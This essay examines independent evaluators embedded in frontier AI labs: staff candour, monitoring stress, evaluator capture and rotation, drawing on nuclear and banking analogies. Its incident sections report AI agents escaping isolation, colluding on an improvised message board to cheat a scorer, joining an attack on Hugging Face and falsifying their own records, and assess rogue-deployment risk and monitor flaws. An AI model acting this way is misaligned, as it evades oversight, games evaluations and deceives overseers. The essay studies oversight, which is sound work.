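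Staff may also hold things back for legal reasons, which are less obvious. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry that talking to an outsider breaches them. Homewood and colleagues point out that several American laws may apply to frontier labs, including export controls and consumer protection law. If a review shows that a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond properly, that record could help establish negligence in a later court case. An employee who mentions an unfixed problem may therefore be creating evidence against their employer. Staff who understand this may choose their words carefully even when they trust the evaluator, and a cautious company lawyer may encourage them to.

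Managers can influence what staff say without threatening anyone. Charnock and colleagues note that a predictable inspection date gives a lab time to prepare its documents and influence how staff behave. Even a well-meant briefing on "how to talk to the evaluators" could leave staff thinking there are right answers. A lab would find it much harder to keep this up for a year with an evaluator in the office every day.

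Homewood et al. and Charnock et al. both warn that employees may move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see. An engineer who knows that an outsider reads the team's Slack can phone a colleague or talk in person instead. The evaluator may then see a quiet channel and think the team has no serious disagreements.

If staff avoid writing things down because an evaluator might read them, the lab would suffer too. When an AI agent does something unexpected, engineers often need to know why someone changed a permission six months earlier. They can't look up the reason if the two people involved settled it by phone.

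### Time and strain

Helping an evaluator takes time. Employees give interviews and demonstrations, lawyers may have to check documents before releasing them, and security staff arrange devices and escorts. The review takes longer if knowledge is scattered across several teams. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh this effort, and point out that much of the setup resembles what a lab already does for a new employee. Neither they nor Homewood and colleagues measure the hours involved. The work is likely to fall on the few people who understand a given monitoring system well, and the evaluator most needs these people to be candid. Engineers who have to explain the same pipeline repeatedly during a deadline may start giving shorter answers.

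Being observed can itself be stressful, too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a 2020 preprint by Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled studies of electronic performance monitoring, in which employers use technology to record and analyse how people work. It covers 73 independent samples and 17,512 people. One analysis compares monitored people with unmonitored people, and another compares different ways of monitoring. The table gives some results from the first analysis as correlations, where zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

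| Outcome under monitoring | Studies | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and strain | 21 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Sense that privacy is invaded | 4 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Job satisfaction | 11 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |
| Task performance | 26 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Overall performance | 37 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |

The stress result is the firmest, though its correlation of 0.19 is modest. With groups of equal size and normally distributed stress, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. The privacy effect looks larger but rests on only four studies, which is why its interval is wide. Employers seem to gain little. Monitored people did slightly better at their core tasks, but the interval for overall performance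 includes zero.

Workers' attitudes depended to some extent on the purpose of the monitoring. Where employers used it to judge performance, attitudes were worse than those of unmonitored people (a correlation of −0.20). Where it served safety or administrative purposes, attitudes were very slightly better (0.05), although only three studies measured this. Attitudes were also better where monitoring methods were more transparent and less invasive. Ravid and colleagues concluded that people tend to find monitoring stressful whatever form it takes, but their estimate of stress for safety monitoring comes from four studies, and its interval includes zero. The later journal version, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, uses 94 samples, so its estimates may differ from the preprint's.

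An embedded evaluator studies the lab's systems, doesn't track how individual employees work and has no say over promotions. Of the kinds of workplace monitoring, this is closest to monitoring for safety, where the evidence of harm is weakest. But an engineer who spent a year building a monitor may well feel judged when the evaluator breaks it. The lab can add to the strain if it logs whom the evaluator meets as a precaution, because employees may worry more about those logs than about the evaluator.

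### Distrust among colleagues

Staff may also begin to distrust each other. Evidence on this is hard to find, because few workplaces know how many informers they have. The best evidence comes from a much harsher setting, East Germany, where many of the Stasi (Ministry for State Security) files on informers survived.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used these records to study how informers affected trust. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84 per cent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People they reported could lose a promotion, a job or a university place, or go to prison, and their families often suffered too. Most people knew the network existed, but not who belonged to it.

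Some counties had many more informers than others, but simply comparing them could mislead, because the Stasi might have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state. Although almost all East German policy came from Berlin, each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. To remove the effect of local reasons for recruiting informers, they used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district. The paired counties didn't differ significantly on measures from the 1920s and 1930s such as voter turnout and unemployment, which makes it less likely that the results reflect older differences.

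The economists then used a long-running household survey and assigned respondents to the county where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had since moved. Where informer density was one standard deviation higher, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 people, trust in strangers was 0.098 standard deviations lower. Reciprocal behaviour, which predicts how well people cooperate, was 0.183 standard deviations lower, and monthly income was €84 lower.

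The effect on any one person's trust is small. But the survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved, and many of the people affected had probably never knowingly met an informer. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020) reached the same main conclusions in the peer-reviewed version.

A declared evaluator differs from a Stasi informer in almost every morally important way. The evaluator works openly, examines AI systems and the lab's practices, can't imprison anyone, and doesn't fake friendship to collect evidence. An unhappy employee can leave the lab, whereas East Germans could hardly leave the country. The study measured trust in strangers across whole counties, so its figures can't be used to estimate how an evaluator would affect trust among colleagues.

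The comparison is still useful because it shows that secret reporting can do lasting damage to trust between people who had nothing to do with it. Openness about the evaluator's role removes only part of the secrecy. Suppose a report describes a flaw that only eight engineers knew about, and the evaluator rightly refuses to say who mentioned it. The engineers can tell that one of them probably talked, but those who didn't talk don't know who did. If the lab starts looking for the source, they have a reason to be careful with each other as well as with the evaluator.

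An evaluator's questions about how a monitor works give colleagues little reason to fear each other, but questions about what a particular person did give them more. After an incident, though, the evaluator may have to ask who dismissed the alert.

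## What evaluators on site have found and missed

Outside evaluators have worked inside frontier labs only a few times, and only briefly. Some of their findings depended on being on site and some on talking to staff, but many came from data that a lab could in principle have sent them. When evaluators can get an answer from data, they don't have to ask employees to take the risk of talking to them.

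### The pilot at Anthropic

For three weeks in March 2026, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic with access to part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

An outsider working from documents would have struggled to do this. A lab could build a copy of its monitoring system for remote evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would find it hard to verify that the copy matched the real system, which changes constantly. So the researcher probably needed the live system. They may not have needed to be in the office, since an Anthropic employee working from home could presumably have run the same tests. Working on site mainly gives the lab more control over sensitive material, which makes it more willing to grant deep access. Charnock and colleagues consider this access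 the main benefit of embedding.

The result is hard to interpret, though, because nobody knows how many flaws the researcher missed. A lab could get a rough idea by having two evaluators search the same system separately. Suppose the first finds ten flaws, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second evaluator has found four of the first evaluator's ten, or 40 per cent. If the second evaluator also found about 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. Biologists use much the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, which seems likely, but even a low estimate would be more useful than a list of flaws with no total.

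### The Frontier Risk Report

METR used the pilot as evidence in a much wider study, its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's questionnaire and let it test their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the other evidence, which included six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), eight open-ended challenges and incidents the companies had privately reported to METR. One of the challenges was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR assessed each company's use of AI over a period, rather than a single model at its release, and designed the exercise to be repeatable.

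METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

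The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own appendices, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now. They could also withdraw without any public record that they had taken part, so readers can't tell whether more than four companies started.

Most of this evidence didn't require an evaluator on site. METR needed answers, access to models and permission to publish. Because it worked remotely with several companies, it could compare them, which an evaluator confined to one lab can't do.

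The report is weakest where METR had to trust what the companies told it. For example, METR expected monitoring to work partly because the most advanced models still had to reason in readable text to solve hard problems. Some of the evidence for this came from METR's own tests of models doing tasks without such reasoning, but METR also relied on what the companies told it about model architecture and on their statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. An evaluator with access to training code and records could check those statements. The report's on-site test of working monitors also covered only one of the four companies, Anthropic.

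### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR set out how outsiders could investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour after an incident. The Decoder reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months. On 29 July, METR agreed to a two-day investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that was extended from two days to six. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly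 to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

The investigators reached these conclusions only after asking for more data several times.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 at first, then 1.2 million | Unable to draw confident conclusions |
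| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly all of the relevant activity covered |

The investigators also measured how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced six. It also repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced about a quarter of them. When the investigators tried again with the larger set of transcripts, they traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent.

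The missing transcripts affected the findings. OpenAI had picked the original 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they gave a poor view of the days of collaboration leading up to it. With the fuller set, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of transcripts. They also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

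None of this strictly required anyone to be on site, but the investigators had to know what to ask for, and asking OpenAI's researchers how they had put the data together helped. The investigators also had some leverage. In early August they had requested broader data, and offered to go ahead without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose to have them go ahead because collecting everything would take too long. After the investigators wrote in their next draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited them back.

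#### What staff added

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. Several said that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI gave a similar account in a public talk at the Black Hat security conference, so an outsider could have learned this without an interview. Another researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board.

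Both remarks, made in interviews, suggest where the behaviour came from, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue that question. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI had added. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

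The remarks about May also show a limitation of periodic reviews. METR gathered the evidence for its Frontier Risk Report in February and March, too early to find the message boards. An evaluator working at OpenAI through the spring might have heard about them, if staff had noticed them by then.

#### What the investigators could not do

The investigators couldn't query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If so, employee-like access wouldn't have helped. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but couldn't test whether the model would do the same in a new situation.

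More troublingly, the investigators couldn't read most of the evidence themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made malicious behaviour look more innocent than it was.

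GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later wrote that its output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". These doubts don't seriously undermine the main finding that large numbers of agents had worked together, because that rests on thousands of messages and the sampling checks. I would put less weight on details such as why particular agents joined the attack.

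The evidence had to stay on OpenAI's premises, which made checking even harder. The investigators did a lot of their writing elsewhere, and in several footnotes they acknowledge adding an anecdote after leaving and being unable to go back to confirm it. Extra people and more time with the transcripts would have helped more than extra interviews.

Remote testing had already found part of the problem. On 26 June, less than two weeks before the agents turned OpenAI's internal software store into a message board, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same software setup. But that test couldn't show what would happen when thousands of such agents shared the store. Someone reviewing the agents' permissions from inside OpenAI might have asked about the store, but they would have had to recognise that an ordinary tool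 could be dangerous.

### Results since the summer

METR announced in October that its three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, run with Redwood, had also found new vulnerabilities. In both monitoring exercises, one or two outsiders needed only three weeks to find flaws that the lab had missed. They probably succeeded as much because these monitoring systems are new as because the evaluators were skilled. If later exercises of the same size find much less, that would suggest progress.

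In November, METR also published a different kind of study, on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI itself was contributing. Its researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. They estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

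The evidence for the trend is mostly data, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Explaining why the trend has sped up is harder and depends more on talking to researchers, who can describe which work AI has taken over and what still slows them down. METR believed that AI accounted for much of the acceleration, but its team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thought the size of AI's contribution was hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

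McCandlish also said this work was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme and had begun well before it, so the study isn't a result of that programme, even though it used staff interviews and sensitive internal data. The six METR employees at Anthropic started only in October, and OpenAI announced its four assessments in mid-November. Apollo's assessment is due to last four months, so its findings may not appear before spring 2027.

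### What resident inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

These engagements were too short to show what a permanent presence would catch or overlook. Nuclear power has a much longer record, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Over several years, boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure.

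In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the failure. NRC inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance or fully reported them. The NRC also considered the plant's owner a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

Being on site gave the inspectors a chance to see the warning signs, but familiarity may have made those signs easier to dismiss. An evaluator inside an AI lab who watches a team close the same alert fifty times without consequences may likewise start to assume, like the team, that the next one is harmless. A newcomer is more likely to ask about it, which is a reason to rotate evaluators even though staff would have to get to know someone new.

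At Davis-Besse, too, the NRC could not rely on what employees told it. In 2006 the plant's operator admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while trying to keep the reactor running past a proposed shutdown date, and agreed to pay $28 million.

The search that exposed the hole began after inspections at a plant in South Carolina revealed serious cracks in similar equipment. In 2001, the NRC pressed operators of reactors of this type to check theirs, which it could do because it oversaw all of them. The restrictions that separate METR's team at Anthropic from METR's other staff would make it much harder to use a finding at one lab to prompt checks at another.

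### How thinner supervision affected banks

Davis-Besse doesn't show that resident inspectors are useless, because they can also deter neglect. Deterrence is harder to measure than fault-finding. Nobody can count the repairs that plant owners made only because an inspector might notice, and those repairs left inspectors no fault to find. One way to study deterrence is to look at what happens when supervision suddenly weakens for reasons unrelated to the firms concerned.

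*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, examines what happened when a group of lenders temporarily received less supervision. In 1983 a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, American lenders that mainly financed homes, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Most of its supervisory staff didn't move, and examinations in the region dropped sharply until the office rebuilt its workforce. Lenders in the region took more risks than similar lenders that remained under normal supervision elsewhere, and their risk-taking led to more failures. The region's economy also suffered when oil prices collapsed in 1986, so the change in risk-taking is better evidence of the effect of reduced supervision than the failures are.

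This is good evidence that supervision can change behaviour even when the rules stay the same. But the examiners visited lenders periodically, so the study can't show whether keeping someone on site permanently works better. The examiners also had a regulator's powers. An embedded evaluator can't fine a lab or stop a training run, and can mainly threaten an unfavourable report, which the lab may partly redact. Embedded evaluators therefore probably deter labs less, unless the lab particularly cares about its reputation or a government acts on the findings.

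It will also be hard to tell whether embedded evaluators deter anything. If Anthropic reports more incidents next year, that could be because its models are behaving worse or because six more people are looking. Repeating the same test at intervals would be more informative, especially if staff don't know the date in advance.

### When a clean report should reassure the public

Labs and governments also want evaluators to reassure the public. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to give the public a better-informed account of the benefits and risks. But a clean report should reassure people only to the extent that the evaluators were likely to notice a problem.

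Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab has a serious flaw in its monitoring, and an evaluator reports finding nothing. If the evaluator would catch such a flaw nine times out of ten, the chance that it exists falls to about 4 per cent. If the evaluator would catch it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 28 per cent, and the public has learned almost nothing from the report, though its headline could be the same.

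People living near Davis-Besse could have known that federal inspectors worked at the plant, but not that they were overlooking signs of corrosion. Similarly, the public can know that an AI lab has outside evaluators in its offices without knowing what they would notice. Wijk and colleagues' sampling check is useful because it gave readers a way to judge how much of the agents' activity the investigators might have missed.

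## Owing duties to staff, the lab and the public at once

Embedded evaluators have a dual role, meaning they owe duties to staff, the lab and the public, whose interests can conflict. For example, an evaluator may hesitate to report a problem if the engineer who pointed it out asked them not to.

Staff expect discretion. An engineer who admits to a shortcut over coffee assumes the evaluator won't repeat it to their manager. This duty is usually unwritten and depends on what the evaluator has said or allowed the engineer to believe. The lab's contract obliges the evaluator to keep its secrets. The evaluation organisation expects a full account of whatever bears on the risk, and the public depends on that account too.

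The engineer can release the evaluator from the duty of discretion by agreeing that they may use a remark, and the lab can waive confidentiality for a document. But nobody at the lab can excuse the evaluator from the duty of candour, because the evaluator owes it to people outside the lab.

### A skipped safety check

Suppose a lab requires its teams to test the monitoring before each new model goes into internal use. An engineer tells the evaluator that last month the team skipped the test to meet a deadline and marked it as done. Only four people know this, and the engineer asks the evaluator not to tell anyone else.

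If the evaluator keeps quiet, their report will probably list the test among the lab's safeguards, and they will be vouching for something they have reason to think is false. They could leave the test out, but then readers would not know anything was wrong with it.

If the evaluator reports the skipped test without naming anyone, the lab has four suspects. The lab will also find out before the public does if evaluators share their full private findings with it before publishing, as Charnock and colleagues assume.

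A better option is to ask for the test results from the last ten internal releases. If the team did skip the test, one set of results will be missing, and the evaluator can report the gap from the records. Such a broad request reveals little about what prompted it. But the engineer asked for the information to go no further, and the evaluator has acted on it. That is a betrayal if the engineer meant "don't do anything", but not if they meant "don't name me", so the evaluator should ask which they mean as soon as they make the request. If they mean "don't do anything", the evaluator should say straight away that they can't agree to that. The engineer might then prefer to raise the matter with their team themselves.

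The timing of the engineer's request for confidentiality also matters. An engineer who asks "Can I tell you something in confidence?" before disclosing anything gives the evaluator a chance to set terms. In this case the engineer asked afterwards, so strictly speaking the evaluator has promised nothing, although a sympathetic nod would probably count as a promise.

The evaluator's contract may determine what they can publish, as Apollo's terms at OpenAI do for remarks by staff. But even if they never mention the skipped test in print, they can't honestly express as much confidence in the lab's testing as they could before they learned of it.

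Evaluators can avoid most of this conflict by promising to keep the names of staff who talk to them confidential, without promising to ignore the facts they learn. Some engineers will then decide not to speak to them.

### Whether building rapport is deceptive

Evaluators rarely hear about skipped tests from people who dislike them, so they have a reason to be friendly. One objection is that this makes their friendliness deceptive:

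1. The evaluator is friendly to staff partly to learn things that could go into a report.
2. Between colleagues, friendliness normally implies that private remarks will stay private.
3. The evaluator knows that staff will assume this, and learns more because they do.
4. It is deceptive to knowingly exploit a false belief that your own behaviour has created.
5. So the evaluator deceives staff, even if everything they tell them is true.

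Someone could object to the fourth premise that deception requires an intention to mislead, which an evaluator who is just being friendly doesn't have. That evaluator may not be deceiving anyone, but they are still taking advantage of a misunderstanding they could correct in one sentence.

The usual objection is to the second premise, on the grounds that everyone knows what the evaluator's job is. If staff have been told how the evaluator will use their remarks and have agreed to talk on that basis, the evaluator has no false belief to exploit. People talk to journalists on similar terms.

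This reply works well for an interview in the first week. By the seventh month, the evaluator and an engineer may be sharing a lift home. The engineer still knows the evaluator's job, but may have come to believe that this particular evaluator would never use a remark made in the car. The original announcement doesn't contradict that belief, and neither of them was thinking about conversations in a car when the engineer agreed to be interviewed.

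Janet Malcolm describes an extreme case in *The Journalist and the Murderer* (1990). In 1979 the writer Joe McGinniss lived with the defence team of Jeffrey MacDonald, a former army doctor on trial for murdering his wife and daughters. MacDonald knew that McGinniss was writing a book about him and had signed a release. After the conviction, McGinniss kept sending him warm, sympathetic letters even though he had come to believe MacDonald was guilty, as his book later said. MacDonald sued him from prison. The jury failed to agree, with five of the six jurors siding with MacDonald, and McGinniss settled. McGinniss had never hidden that he was writing a book, but his letters encouraged MacDonald to forget that the book might go against him.

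So a declared role removes the deception only while the evaluator keeps reminding people of it. In the car, the evaluator could say "You know I'd have to follow that up" before the engineer finishes the story. Asking permission before using anything a friend said off duty would also help.

An evaluator who fakes friendship with the engineers is deceiving them, but one who really likes them will find it harder to write that their monitor doesn't work.

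### Warnings from law and psychiatry

Lawyers and psychiatrists also question people who may mistake whose side they are on, and both professions have developed warnings for this.

The Upjohn warning takes its name from *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about a drug company whose lawyers had questioned employees about payments to foreign officials. The court ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer out of court, could cover such conversations. But the privilege belonged to the company, because the company was the lawyers' client. Lawyers who interview employees in internal investigations therefore warn them that they represent the company and not the employee. They also explain that the conversation is privileged, but that the company alone can waive the privilege and pass on what the employee said, even to prosecutors. An employee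 told only that the conversation was confidential might think the confidentiality protected them.

Evaluators should put their own warning in writing, because people can later disagree about whether anyone gave it. Prosecutors wanted to use what William Ruehle, finance chief of the chipmaker Broadcom, had told the company's lawyers. One of the lawyers testified that he had warned Ruehle, but Ruehle didn't remember it and the interview notes didn't mention it. In 2009 an appeals court let prosecutors use the statements anyway, because Ruehle had known that the lawyers would pass the information to Broadcom's auditors.

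A forensic psychiatrist examines people for a court or a lawyer but does not treat them, a difference that someone talking to a sympathetic doctor may easily miss. In *Estelle v. Smith*, also decided in 1981, a psychiatrist examined a Texas defendant to see whether he was fit to stand trial, then used the interview to testify that the defendant would remain dangerous. The jury sentenced the defendant to death. The Supreme Court upheld the lower courts' decision to throw out the sentence, partly because nobody had warned him that his words could be used in this way. Forensic psychiatrists now commonly begin by explaining who they are working for, that the interview is not treatment, and that what the person says may appear in a report or in court.

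*On Wearing Two Hats* (Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky, 1997) argues that a warning is often not enough, and that therapists should avoid acting as expert witnesses about their own patients. A therapist provisionally believes the patient and keeps what they say private, while a forensic examiner doubts the person's account, checks it against records and other people, and reports the result. A patient who knows the therapist may testify begins to weigh each disclosure for its effect on the case. Even when an examiner uses empathy legitimately, the person examined may feel betrayed on reading the report. Strasburger et al. also doubt that an initial disclaimer can do much about a patient's unconscious hopes for the relationship.

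They argue from professional experience and don't measure how often this harms patients. Many of their colleagues disagreed. In a 1989 survey they cite, 71 per cent of forensic psychiatrists saw no ethical problem in combining the two roles, and only 14.5 per cent saw one. *Psychotherapist Versus Expert Witness*, a published response, takes a more practical view. When a clinician can't avoid the conflict, their first duty is to discuss it with the patient and get informed consent, instead of simply announcing a rule.

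Evaluators don't treat anyone, so their conflict is milder than a therapist's. But an evaluator may spend a year in the office, while a forensic examination may last a few hours, so staff have much longer to forget the warning. Even for short examinations, the ethics guidelines of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law tell psychiatrists to remember that a person may come to believe they are receiving treatment despite the warning. Strasburger and colleagues also cite advice that an examiner should be ready to withdraw if the examination turns into therapy. An evaluator could likewise hand a finding to a colleague if it concerns someone who has become a close friend.

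### What to say at a first meeting

An evaluator who took these warnings seriously might say something like this:

> I work for an outside evaluation organisation, not for this company and not for you. I'm here to find out how well the company controls its AI agents, and I'll write a report about it. The company will see the report before the public does and can ask me to remove some kinds of information. I take notes, and others on my team can read them. I'll keep your name out of the report, but if only a few people know what you've told me, someone may guess it was you, and a court could order us to hand over the notes. If you want to tell me something in confidence, please say so first. I can agree not to name you, but I can't agree to forget what you said, and I may look for the same thing in the records. If I think people could get badly hurt, I'll raise it even if you ask me not to,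 and I'll try to tell you before I do. All of this also applies outside interviews, such as at lunch, and I'll ask you before I quote anything you say there. I'm not your lawyer and I can't protect your job. You don't have to talk to me, and I won't tell your manager if you'd rather not.

The evaluator has to check that the lab's terms allow all of this. The last promise does little good if an escort sits in on the meeting or the lab logs who attended. If the lab has an approved-contact list, the evaluator should also admit that the lab chose whom they could talk to.

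Telling staff "This applies at lunch too" will make some lunches awkward, but an evaluator couldn't keep a promise that lunch doesn't count. Once they hear that a team skipped a test, they can't go back to believing that it ran. If the evaluator offers to ask before quoting people, staff can decide whether their words are used, but the evaluator may still investigate what they said.

The statement will deter some staff from talking to evaluators. Many of them would have spoken only because they misunderstood the risk, and the deception argument suggests that evaluators have no right to information gained that way. Evaluators should also give staff the statement on paper and repeat its main points every few months.

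### Capture at the New York Fed

Even if a warning stops staff from misunderstanding the evaluator, the evaluator may still go easy on them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, has left an unusually full record of this problem.

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia professor and former banker, to work out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight of the bank's senior vice presidents. One supervisor told them, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, senior officers asked Beim to delete the quotation from his report, and he refused.

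*Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes two things people mean by "regulatory capture". In what Beim called the strong form, a regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competition. In the weak form, it fails to enforce rules that the companies dislike. He had found a great deal of the weak form at the New York Fed, but no evidence that the Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

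Beim blamed this timidity partly on ambition. Examiners wanted to agree with their bosses, and he believed that the bright mid-career ones all hoped for a better-paid job at a bank. He wanted Congress to make regulators wait three years after leaving government before working in the industry they had regulated.

Beim's other explanation applies more directly to AI labs. Regulators can demand data, but they need bankers to explain what it means. When Beim was building a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, New York Fed officials asked him to explain it. After he had spent several hours doing so, they still had only an elementary understanding. He argued that people give such explanations willingly only if the relationship is collaborative, so regulators become deferential to keep it that way. METR takes no payment that could sway it, but its staff still need engineers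 to explain why a monitor ignores certain traffic.

After Beim's report, the New York Fed hired hundreds of examiners and stationed them inside banks, according to Fortune (2014). One of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, was placed at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest was inadequate, and her superiors pressed her to change her mind. She responded by secretly recording 46 hours of meetings with a device on her key chain. In the recordings, described in NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, one official calls a Goldman transaction "legal but shady". Beim testified that the lead supervisor, Mike Silva, could be heard promising colleagues he would press Goldman hard, then behaving timidly when the time came.

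The New York Fed fired Segarra after seven months. She sued for retaliation, but ProPublica reported that a judge dismissed the case because the facts didn't fit the statute she had relied on. The judge did not decide whether she was right. The New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision and, according to PBS, told reporters that it had fired her entirely for poor performance. Dudley defended the senior supervisors who had overruled her, saying they believed Goldman did have a conflicts policy. But in November 2014, Fortune reported, the Federal Reserve announced a review of whether examiners were telling their superiors everything they found.

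The recordings come from one side of an employment dispute, and reasonable supervisors can disagree about whether a bad policy still counts as a policy. In one excerpt PBS quotes, Segarra offers to call Goldman's policy "very poor" but won't agree that it is a policy. The recordings also don't show that working close to bankers made anyone lenient. Segarra worked inside Goldman too, and she reached the harshest conclusion, perhaps because she was new. Beim had found that officers deferred to their superiors as well as to the banks, which could explain much of what Segarra recorded.

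### Evidence from factory auditors

Better evidence that familiarity affects judgement comes from *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally audited before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit, and when the audit team had less training or experience.

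These auditors weren't assigned at random, so factories that saw the same auditor twice may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A returning auditor might also have found fewer violations because the factory had fixed some. Still, if short, occasional visits are enough to create familiarity, daily contact in an AI lab could plausibly create more.

The obvious remedy is to replace evaluators who have become familiar. But the result for training and experience suggests that a lab's evaluation team may find less if it replaces a familiar expert with an unfamiliar beginner, even if the beginner brings a fresh perspective.

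### Rotation and outside review

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists rotation, along with how auditors are selected and paid, among the conditions that affect auditors' independence. The NRC normally moves its resident nuclear inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, although the accounting firm can keep the client. Rotating individual evaluators within the same organisation would suit AI labs, because so few organisations can do the work.

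An evaluation organisation could also stagger the changes. With a team of six, it might replace two people every six months. Each evaluator would then stay for 18 months, and after every change four of the six would already know the lab and two would be new.

Rotating evaluators still loses knowledge. Charnock and colleagues point out that new evaluators have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and that evaluation organisations need enough people to rotate. A departing evaluator can write down much of the technical knowledge, such as which system feeds which monitor.

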